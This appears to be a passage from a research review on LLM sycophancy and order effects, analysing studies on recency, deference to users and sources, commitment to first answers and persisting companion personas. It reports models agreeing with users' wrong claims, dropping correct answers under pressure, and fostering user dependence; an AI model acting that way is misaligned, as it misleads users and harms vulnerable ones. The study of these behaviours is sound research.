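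The table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user. The last three columns give the results, in nats, of applying the formula above to these percentages, with the correct answer as the claim.

| Model | User right, first | User right, last | User wrong, first | User wrong, last | User effect | Position effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 2.0 | 4.8 | −0.93 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
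| Mistral Large | 80.1 | 89.0 | 4.9 | 7.0 | −0.51 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 85.2 | 17.9 | 24.5 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.0 | 99.0 | 12.5 | 23.9 | 0.90 | −0.82 | −0.43 |

All four models sided with the user more often when the user spoke last, whether the user was right or wrong. This is a recency effect, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. GPT-4o agreed with correct users only 0.8 percentage points more often when they spoke last, while Gemini agreed with incorrect users 11.4 points more often.

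Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, but Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that training for fairness made these last two models overcompensate when agreeing with the user meant someone else would lose the bet. The preference for the friend disappeared in a version without a bet, where the prompt contained only one person's answer and the user asked either "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" A model's tendency to side with its user can therefore depend on whether someone else would lose.

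The prompts listed the reply "You" before the reply "Friend". A preference for the first-listed reply would count as part of the user effect, so the estimates of that effect are less reliable than the estimates for speaking order.

In log-odds, the effects of sycophancy and recency mostly add up, though Ben Natan and Tsur describe them as reinforcing each other. A positive user effect and a recency effect both favour a user who speaks last, so agreement is highest there even if neither effect strengthens the other. The interaction is positive in some models and negative in others. Gemini's is the largest, but it depends heavily on the 99% in the second column. If that figure were 98%, a difference of about one question, the interaction would shrink from −0.43 to −0.25.

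The study's p-values, most of them below 0.001, exaggerate the evidence. The researchers sent each prompt 50 times at temperature zero and treated the results as separate observations, so each cell of the table has 5,000 answers from only 100 questions. Claude's increase from 2.0% to 4.8% is a net change of about three questions, and Gemini's from 12.5% to 23.9% is about eleven. All eight comparisons favour the last speaker, which is better evidence than the p-values, although the comparisons share the same questions.

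When the bet was between two of the user's friends, only Gemini and Mistral leaned significantly towards the second friend, deviating from an even split by 6.95% and 3.11%. GPT-4o and Claude showed no significant lean, so the results don't show that every model favours the last speaker in any dispute. Having the user in the bet might have increased the effect in GPT-4o and Claude, but the replies also changed, from "You" and "Friend" in bets with the user to "First" and "Second" in bets between friends.

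It is also unclear which Gemini model took part. The abstract names Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the methods section lists Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Rival parties in a legal case

Legal disputes also let researchers test how models choose between two speakers other than the user, with full arguments instead of short answers. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Some models wrote arguments for each party, and others read both sides and ruled. The researchers then repeated one set of trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order.

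Of the 20 judges tested, two significantly favoured the party presented first, five favoured the party presented second, and thirteen showed no significant lean. This count treats the same model with different reasoning settings as separate judges. Mistral Small had the strongest lean, ruling for the first party in only 35% of trials. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant lean at any reasoning setting tested.

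Reversing the order still changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate, but it ruled for the first party 51% of the time, so its changes favored the first and second parties almost equally.

Some of these changes are due to chance. To estimate how many, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments and counted how often it gave its most common ruling. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting did so 92% of the time. Two runs by such a judge would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the unusual rulings are spread across cases, so its 11% rate of changed winners may be entirely due to chance. For GPT-5-nano, the same calculation gives 28% to 40%, well below its 58% rate of changed winners. The comparison is rough because adding arguments can make a ruling more or less stable,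 but it suggests that order affected the weakest judge and perhaps not the strongest.

In a debate, speakers respond to one another's arguments, unlike in these independent submissions. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that the first speaker has an advantage in debates among several AI agents.

### An expert's claim before or after the question

Placing a claim before or after the question differs from changing the order of two speakers, because there may be no opposing speaker. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five small models four-option exam questions, along with a biography of an invented expert and a statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. They used 285 questions and endorsed each of the three wrong answers in turn, making 855 prompts per arrangement.

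All five models chose the expert's wrong answer more often in the "question first" arrangement than in the "claim first" one. The increase ranged from 2.6 percentage points in the basic version of Llama 3.0 to 9.9 in the basic version of Llama 3.1, where agreement rose from about 50% to 60%, or by 0.4 nats. This difference should not be halved, as it would be in a swap test, because no rival claim changed position at the same time.

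The study describes its two arrangements inconsistently. In the main text, the claim comes before the question in one arrangement and after it in the other. But the appendix that defines the arrangements puts the question first in both and swaps only the expert's biography and the claim. If the appendix is right, the claim was more persuasive when it came after the biography and closer to the answer, and the result doesn't show whether claims work better before or after a question. Either way, the later placement was more persuasive, which again goes against primacy.

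Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. In four of the five models, the bare claim accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model adopted the claim than when it did not. This fits the earlier finding in *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) that an unsupported opinion from the user led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

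They then used steering to reduce agreement with the false claim. They blanked out the five most influential words or word parts in each prompt, recorded how the model's internal state changed, and averaged the change over up to 50 prompts to get a correction. Agreement fell in all 30 combinations of model and arrangement, with the largest fall, from 96.1% to 25.1%, in Llama 3.0's chat version facing two experts.

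This result is less impressive than it looks, because the steered models may have stopped using the question as well as the expert. After steering, the best results for four of the five models were matches with the endorsed wrong answer in 24.3% to 25.3% of prompts. A model that picked a letter at random, or always picked the same letter, would match it in 25%. A model that ignored the experts and answered 70% of the questions correctly would match it only about 10% of the time, since its errors would be divided among three wrong answers. Accuracy on the questions would therefore be a better test than agreement with the expert. The published formula also adds the direction associated with the influential words, although subtracting it would seem the natural way to reduce their influence. The researchers also chose the strength of the correction using prompts from the same set on which they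 evaluated it.

### An objection in a later turn

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a counterargument persuades a model more when a user raises it after the model has answered than when the model compares both answers side by side. They collected multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed, then showed each model another model's reasoning and answer. In one condition, the user presented these as a follow-up to the model's own answer. In the other, the model saw both responses in a single prompt and had to judge which was correct.

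On average, eight models accepted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time in side-by-side judging. The gap was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, at 86.0% against 56.5%. GPT-4o-mini accepted the counterargument less often as a follow-up (37.6%) than in side-by-side judging (46.1%). For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, the difference in the overall rate was not statistically significant.

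This looks like an advantage for the later speaker, but the two conditions differ in several other ways:

- In the conversation, the earlier answer appears in the model's own turn. In the comparison, it is an unattributed response, so the model has no visible commitment to it.
- The counterargument comes from the user in the conversation and from nobody in particular in the comparison.
- The follow-up requires the model to reply with a letter only. The judging prompt asks it to analyse both lines of reasoning before it answers.
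- The judging prompt describes the responses as conflicting and asks which is correct, while the follow-up asks the model to assess the new reasoning.

The order of the two answers may have been the same in both conditions, because Kim and Khashabi describe the judging condition with the original answer before the challenging one, as in the conversation. They report no version with the two answers swapped, so a preference for one position could also have raised or lowered the judging figure. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second text when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge*, and a similar bias here would help explain its reversed result.

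The position of the formatting instruction can also affect how often a model abandons a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) moved this instruction, unchanged, from the user's objection to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers 42.8% of the time, down from 54.7%, while its rate of correcting wrong answers barely changed. The move had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. An instruction to reply with a letter may stop some models from working through the objection before they accept it.

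Wording made a larger difference than the conversational setting did. When the user's follow-up presented another answer as reasoning to assess but gave only the letter, models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time on average. When the user wrote that the answer "should be" that letter, they adopted it 84.5% of the time. Neither follow-up offered a supporting argument, and both came at the same point in the conversation, so position can't explain the gap of 60 percentage points.

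The conversational setting also made models somewhat less accurate. They accepted correct counterarguments about 11 points more often than when judging, and incorrect ones about 14 points more often.

Suttle and Lillis provide a closer comparison, because they used the same legal argument in both settings. They first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite ruling, either in a fresh prompt that didn't mention the earlier decision or after the decision in the same conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its ruling in 11% of fresh prompts and 55% of conversations. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning changed its ruling more often in fresh prompts (19%) than in conversations (6%).

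The conversation adds two influences, pressure to agree with the user and a tendency for the model to stick to its own earlier answer. The Claude models seem to have responded more to the user, while the tendency to stick to an earlier answer could explain GPT-5.1's result. Counting only which turn a model sided with would not separate these influences.

### Deference as too much weight on the context

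If models yield to users only to please them, they should yield less when the claim comes from someone else or when the user won't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of this behaviour comes from a broader tendency to revise answers in response to information in the context. That tendency is often useful, but it leads to sycophancy about facts when a model gives a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

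Bayes' rule shows the difference between a warranted revision and an excessive one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives its own a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. If a user who is right 60% of the time picks the other answer, the model should divide its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which lowers the probability to 0.93, and keep its answer. If instead a textbook that is right 99% of the time gives the other answer, the model should divide its odds by 0.99/0.01 = 99, which lowers the probability to 0.16, and change its answer. Real conversations rarely provide these percentages, so Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as an ideal and do not calculate the correct revision for each prompt.

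Researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on hard multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly. They added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and attributed it variously to the user, an unnamed third party, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models had to reply with only a letter.

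Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than users did. Users had more influence than an unnamed third party, but this difference was smaller than the effect of apparent reliability. The models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher (20%, 50% or 90%). A lookup tool was especially persuasive. For most models, a user's report of the tool's output worked nearly as well as the output itself, which suggests that the apparent strength of the evidence mattered more than whether it came from the user or the tool.

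These models were more sensitive to credentials than those in *When Truth Is Overridden*. One possible reason is that the earlier experiment varied the expertise of users, while this one attributed claims to professors, textbooks and tools. These models are also newer.

Shapira and colleagues tested models on prompts in which the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers. When a model abandoned its correct answer, it sided more often with the source that appeared more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. The researchers counterbalanced which wrong answer each side endorsed and which side spoke first, so order can't explain the source's overall advantage. They don't report results for each order, so it is unknown whether speaking first or last helped either side.

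Another experiment tested whether a user's false claim affects models differently when the user will also see the answer. In one condition, the models were told that the user would see their answer and could respond. In the other, they were told that only an independent grader would see it. In both, they were told that they would be scored only on correctness. The false claim had a similar effect in both conditions.

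Such a null result could mean that the models had ignored the information about their audience. To check, the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and whether the user could respond. They also added a choice between two actions, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply, so the better action depended on the audience. These checks suggest that the models understood the conditions, but they do not rule out a habit of agreeing with users that the models learned in training and keep even when no user is watching.

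### Resisting users and resisting good evidence

If deference to users is part of a general response to context, a model that resists users may also resist sound corrections. To test this, Shapira and colleagues used a mix of questions that a model had previously answered correctly or incorrectly. They followed each question with a suggested answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if it had been wrong.

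Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Replacing the user with a credible source raised the log-odds of adoption by 0.33 nats in Opus and 2.63 nats in Sonnet. Sonnet gave in to users far more often than Opus, but it also distinguished more sharply between users and credible sources.

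Opus may simply have been more confident in its first answers, and a confident model should need stronger evidence to change them. To address this, the researchers also compared each model with itself, using system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. With these prompts, the models adopted fewer suggestions from users, but also fewer from credible sources. Larger reductions for users tended to accompany larger reductions for sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two open-weight models, where the researchers also tried steering.

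They then looked for a shared cause inside those two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported giving in to users but seemed unimportant for ordinary questions and instructions. Setting these parameters to zero reduced sycophancy, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and left performance on general tests almost unchanged. It also made the models less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake.

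When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected parameters were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same parameters. The researchers ran this part of the study on two fairly small models, and the frontier models may be organised differently.

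Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained models to resist user pressure. They measured how often four open-weight models dropped a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer after receiving a reference note. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B dropped correct answers in 70.5% of cases and corrected wrong ones in 60.7%, averaged over four datasets. Training it to withstand pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced unsupported changes by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced justified corrections by 53.7 points.

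The trade-off is common but not inevitable. The same kind of training on a dataset about little-known people and things reduced Llama's unsupported changes by 41.9 points and raised its justified corrections by 9.6 points. Training on both goals together also helped in many cases, but not all.

Another option is self-blinding, in which the model judges a version of the dispute that hides who said what. This should remove the user effect without teaching the model to distrust evidence, but it would not remove any effect of speaking order.

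Ma and colleagues also presented the reference notes as the user's own view, beginning with "I think", and all four models made fewer justified corrections. The rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.7% to 40.0% for Qwen3-8B. The same models often gave in to users who offered no evidence, so a model can give too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion and too little to good evidence from a user.

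## How a model's own first answer affects its later ones

In many conversations, the first claim about a question is the model's own answer. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, the model answers yes, and the doctor then pastes in a trial report that found no effect. If the model still answers yes, this could be a primacy effect, in which the model favors the claim because it came first, or a commitment effect, in which the model keeps the claim because the context shows that the model made it.

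If a model's first answer affects its later ones because of its position, the same claim should have as much influence when someone else makes it at the same point in the conversation. If the effect comes from the model's commitment to its own answer, the claim should have less influence when someone else makes it. The model may also give the same answer twice for the same reasons, so a test needs to compare it with a model that answers again without access to its first answer.

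### Hiding the first answer

People remember what they said, but a model has only its context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this difference to build such a test, which had four steps:

1. The model answered a two-option question about a city's latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option.
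2. A new prompt repeated the question, with the model's first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".
3. The prompt then gave advice from a second model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was also replaced by "xx". The second model did not exist, so the researchers could set its advice and accuracy freely.
4. The model gave its final answer.

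Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, answered 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Most changes followed opposing advice, which led the model to change 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The averages imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones, which reflects randomness in its word choice and small differences between the prompts.

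A visible answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's confidence almost exactly matched the value calculated with Bayes' rule. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, so the increase was unjustified. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026).

### Attributing the answer to someone else

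Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy, and the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a statistically significant difference. The answer was still the first one in the context, so its position alone can't explain why the model had kept it before.

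Two other experiments tested simpler explanations. The first tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without considering the question again. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers in 74.5% of cases and its own correct ones in 8.8%, so it was not just copying. The second tested whether the model trusted anything in its context more than knowledge from its training. When the researchers invented the cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, the model still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible than when it was hidden (17.2% against 33.2%).

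A model can be more confident in an answer that appears in its own turn, even if it didn't choose that answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each of an exam question's four options in either the model's turn or the user's message, then asked how likely that option was to be correct. Across six open-weight models, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers measured it. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points higher. Because the researchers tried every option, most of the answers they placed in the model's turn were wrong.

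Sycophancy would instead make a model more confident in the user's answer. However, at least one pair of prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The result may therefore reflect both the turn in which the answer appeared and the model being told whose answer it was.

A model's first choice can settle its later answers even when that choice is arbitrary. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model secretly chooses one of ten numbered options. When the researchers sampled a choice from the model and added it to the conversation history, the model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time. Keeping to the first choice is correct in this game.

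### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily persuaded

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times what Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreeing advice raised it by only 1.10 times. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain this, because it should inflate the weight of both kinds of advice.

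When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma was equally likely to keep or change a hidden answer in which it had a confidence of 0.96. A model following Bayes' rule would reach this point at a confidence of 0.7. Gemma therefore overreacted to the advice, which should have shifted its log-odds by 0.85 nats but shifted them by about 3.2. Even advice with an accuracy of 50%, which is uninformative on a two-option question, changed half of the answers in which Gemma had a confidence of 0.77.

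The two errors push the model's confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.75, or log-odds of 1.10 nats, that the drug works, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says "no". That advice should subtract 0.85 nats, but the model gives opposing advice 2.5 times its proper weight, so it subtracts 2.12. Seeing its own earlier "yes" adds 1.5 nats, which brings the total to 1.10 + 1.5 − 2.12 = 0.48 nats, a probability of 0.62. The numbers in this example are invented, but they produce errors of roughly the size found in Gemma. The table gives the probability of "yes" in each case.

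| Advice | Bayes' rule | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| "No" from an adviser who is right 70% of the time | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| "No" from an adviser who is right 90% of the time | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The model is too confident in its answer when it receives no advice, and it abandons that answer too completely after strong criticism. With milder criticism, the two errors nearly cancel, and a visible first answer brings the model closer to the correct probability. Similarly, Gemma 3 27B made both errors, but its average confidence in a visible answer after opposing advice was within 0.01 of the ideal.

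The balance differs between models, as the rates of changing an answer after opposing advice show.

| Model | Changed when hidden | Changed when visible | Opposing advice's effect on confidence, relative to Bayes' rule (answer hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

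GPT-4o changed its answer after criticism almost as often when the answer was visible as when it was hidden. But without any advice, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones, so it too showed a commitment effect. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreement than after disagreement. The researchers concluded that it couldn't follow the advice and did not analyse it further.

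This combination helps explain why models often give in to a user's rebuttal even though their own answer came first. All the models in this experiment are now old and answered short factual questions, so the size of each error may differ in current models.

### Whether an existing opinion protects a model from persuasion

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, the death penalty, vaccines and pension reform. A second model played a user, and a third judged which side the assistant took in its last reply. To find each assistant's starting opinion, the researchers had the user act undecided and explore both sides. In new conversations, the user argued for one side over five turns.

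Assistants that started out neutral ended up on the user's side in 77% to 84% of conversations, depending on which model played the user. Assistants that started with an opinion moved to the opposite side in 59% to 71%, so an existing opinion gave some protection. The quality of the arguments mattered more when the assistant already had an opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three models that played the user, succeeded 12.4 percentage points more often than the weakest against existing opinions and 6.3 points more often against neutral assistants.

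How often an assistant gave up its opinion depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did so 6% to 27% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 gave in to Opus 94% of the time.

This protection may not be a commitment effect, because the assistant had expressed its opinion in a separate conversation that was not in the context when the user argued against it. An assistant may have resisted because it had stronger reasons for its view, or because neutral and opinionated assistants were tested on different topics. Some apparent changes are due to chance, since two runs with identical settings received the same verdict only 79.1% of the time.

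The researchers also had the judge assess every turn in a sample of 289 conversations, where the assistant's earlier replies were visible. The verdict stayed the same throughout only 31.5% of the conversations. But most of the changes began with a neutral reply, which commits the assistant to very little.

### Agreement that builds up during reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can also commit to an answer within a single reply. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) examined four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, a simulated user described a personal stake in a topic, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. The models usually answered these questions correctly without the suggestion.

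To find where a model began to agree with the user, Duszenko stopped its reasoning after each sentence and had it finish 20 times from there. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, a user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, asked what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model first leaned towards the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Its fifth sentence mentioned the tsunami and switched to the user's answer, and the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of the user's answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

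In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. At least one appeared in 87% of the replies that agreed with the user, while only 13% of correct replies contained a sentence that pushed as strongly toward the correct answer. The choice of questions may partly explain this difference. If a model already answers correctly 80% of the time, a sentence can lower its accuracy by 50 points but can't raise it by that much.

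Duszenko also trained simple classifiers to predict the agreement from the model's internal state. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, they were 55% to 68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. By the end of the anchor sentence, they were 73% to 78% accurate. Agreement therefore seems to develop mostly as the model writes. But the prompt plays some part, since 68% is well above chance, and a simple classifier may miss a tendency that is already present.

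The anchors show that a model's own early sentences can determine its answer, but not that it matters who wrote them, since the same sentences might be as persuasive if they came from someone else.

### Early assumptions in longer tasks

A model can also answer before it has all the information it needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding and mathematics, into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests he needs 3 hours. Another piece adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that has already answered 3 then has to revise its answer.

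The 15 models averaged about 90% with the full instruction and 65% when it came in pieces. The paper's headline figure of a 39% average drop evidently comes from a different calculation. The models could try again after each new piece, and the conversation ended at the first correct attempt, so they had more chances than with the full instruction. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. They also gave models all the pieces in one message, as a list, to check that splitting the instruction had not removed information.

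These results alone don't show that the earlier attempts caused the errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they did in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took 2,973 finished conversations of the same kind, kept the user's messages, and replaced all the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

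Removing the replies also shortened the context, which might have raised scores by itself. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 of the conversations until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short replacements, so the shorter context did not explain the improvement.

The small average may combine larger gains and losses, because earlier replies can contain useful work as well as mistakes. Li and colleagues next replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction. Most replacements made no difference, but at least one improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. That percentage probably overstates the harm done by earlier replies, because each conversation had about six replacements, any of which could improve the result, and a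 conversation that had already failed a pass-or-fail task could not get worse.

Training can prevent much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer in the early turns and, at the end, to answer as it would have if given the full instructions at once. Its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

None of these experiments reversed the order of two competing claims, so they are not evidence of primacy. The harmful early text was often the model's own guess, made before the user had provided the information that should have corrected it.

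### Separating commitment from position

The two-by-two design that separates a user's influence from the effect of speaking order also works with the model in place of the user. The researcher would write both claims into the conversation, so that the model's choice of answer could not affect which claim was attributed to it.

Suppose the two claims are equally well supported, commitment is worth 0.8 nats, coming first is worth 0.1 and the two effects simply add up. The model would choose a claim with these probabilities:

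| Who made the claim | Claim comes first | Claim comes last |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Someone else | 0.33 | 0.29 |

An ordinary conversation usually provides only two of these cells: the model's claim first (0.71) and someone else's claim last (0.29). A researcher who compared only those two could mistake a strong commitment effect for a strong primacy effect. The same mistake is possible when a persona persists because the model's earlier replies display it.

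Each existing study covers part of this design. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed whose turn contained an answer but included no rival answer. Li and colleagues removed the model's replies, so they could not separate the effect of the replies' content from the effect of who wrote them. Kumaran and colleagues came closest by changing who had supposedly given the first answer, but that answer always came before the advice. In their test, showing Gemma the first answer made it 19.4 percentage points less likely to change that answer when it was Gemma's own, and 1.9 points more likely when it was supposedly another model's. At least for these questions, coming first gave a claim little or no advantage unless the model had made it.

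## Whether early personas and loyalties persist in long conversations

A model's earlier replies show a character as well as an opinion. Suppose a user chats with an assistant whose system prompt tells it to act as a devoted companion. After thirty messages, the company running the service replaces that prompt with an ordinary one, but the assistant still behaves like a companion. The opening seems to have fixed its persona for the rest of the conversation, an effect known as persona lock-in.

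Lock-in combines three predictions: the early persona persists after the text that set it up is gone, outweighs an equal amount of later text portraying another persona, and resists correction. Only the second is a primacy effect.

Suppose the probability of a companion-like reply starts at 0.50. Six turns that portray a companion raise its log-odds by 1 nat, to a probability of 0.73, and six turns that portray a brisk adviser lower its log-odds by 1 nat. If the probability is still 0.73 twenty neutral turns after the companion turns, the persona persists. If the adviser turns then lower it to 0.50, and the reverse order also gives 0.50, there is no primacy. If whichever set comes first counts for an extra 0.3 nats, the probability is 0.57 when the companion turns come first and 0.43 when they come second. The persona could also last through neutral turns but disappear when the user asks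 the assistant to stop.

Four tests help to separate these possibilities. A framing here is any text that sets up a persona.

| Test | Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two framings of equal length | Companion then adviser, against adviser then companion | Primacy, if each framing has more influence when it comes first |
| Delete the opening | The same later turns with and without the opening | Whether the opening still matters or later replies now carry the persona |
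| Add the same framing late | The framing only at the start, against only near the end | Primacy or recency, depending on which placement has more influence |
| Insert neutral turns | Few or many neutral turns before the test question | How quickly the persona fades |

### A persona that outlasts its prompt

The best evidence for persistence comes from *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, July 2026), which measured how an assistant positions itself in a user's life. A judge model scored each reply from 0, which directs the user towards real people, to 6, which presents the assistant as the user's only support. Warmth should not affect the score, so a kind reply that suggests texting a sister scores low, while an equally kind reply that says nobody else understands the user scores high.

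In short conversations, shifts in the model's stated belief did not become fixed. A single assertion shifted it by 0.71 on the study's measure, but the shift shrank by about 80% each turn and ended at 0.056, even though the assertion was still in the context.

Chen then ran conversations of up to 36 turns. One set established a dependent relationship, and another set boundaries and encouraged the user to look outside the relationship. A generic system prompt then replaced the one that had set up the relationship, and both sets continued with identical neutral turns. To measure the persona without influencing it, Chen copied the conversation, added a neutral question to the copy, scored the reply and discarded the copy.

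The two personas stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. After the prompt changed, the dependent state kept 90% to 96% of its original displacement, and the boundary state kept 63% to 77%. The pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, and reached full strength within about six turns.

After the prompt was removed, the replies that the model had written under it remained in the context, so the model could continue in the same manner, perhaps partly through a commitment effect. When a generic assistant with no persona prompt took over a conversation that already had a dependent tone, the state persisted at 0.93, where 1 means no fading.

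Content other than personas also persists. Chen tested several kinds with the same procedure, and facts about the user persisted at 0.78, preferences about topics at 0.58 and the relationship at 0.46. A model that still takes a user's allergy into account after thirty turns is using its context as intended, and it may treat an established relationship as one more fact.

### Why persistence counts against primacy here

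Chen also shuffled the turns that had established each persona, and the gap between the two personas remained, which shows that order within a framing matters little. The first turn could still have special weight, because all the shuffled turns pushed in the same direction and any of them would have made a suitable opening. Testing what happens when a companion framing competes with an adviser framing of equal length would require swapping the order of the two framings.

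Chen also inserted turns that disturbed the established persona. The persona returned to its earlier level if Chen deleted these turns, but hardly recovered if they stayed in the context. Later text therefore had a lasting effect, which is evidence against the idea that the opening fixes the persona permanently.

Chen compares the model to an integrator, which adds up the evidence it receives. A sum is the same in any order, like the log-odds in Bayes' rule, so a perfect integrator would show persistence without primacy. The comparison is only approximate, because a pure sum would not stop growing after six turns. A sum with a cap gives later text more weight. Suppose each companion turn adds 1, each adviser turn subtracts 1, and the total cannot pass 6 in either direction. Twelve companion turns bring the total to 6, and twelve adviser turns then bring it to −6. In the reverse order it ends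 at 6, so the final total matches the later framing in both cases.

Any of three differences could also explain why the persona lasted and the assertion faded: the amount of text, the type of content or the length of the conversation. The assertion was a single statement in a short context, while the persona built up over many turns in a long one.

### How well the study measured the persona

Agreement between human raters was 0.82 (1 is perfect) for replies near the ends of the scale and about 0 for ordinary replies in the middle. More context did not help the judge models agree. On 84 middling replies, two judges' scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply, 0.98 when they also saw the user's last message, and 1.06 when they saw the whole conversation.

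Chen therefore relies only on large differences. A 60-point gap is unlikely to be noise, but one of the two scores can still fall in the unreliable middle of the scale, as with 40 and 100. The persistence percentages are more doubtful, because a state that has lost a third of its displacement has moved towards the range where raters disagree. A separate measure based on word counts correlated only moderately with the judge's scores (0.40).

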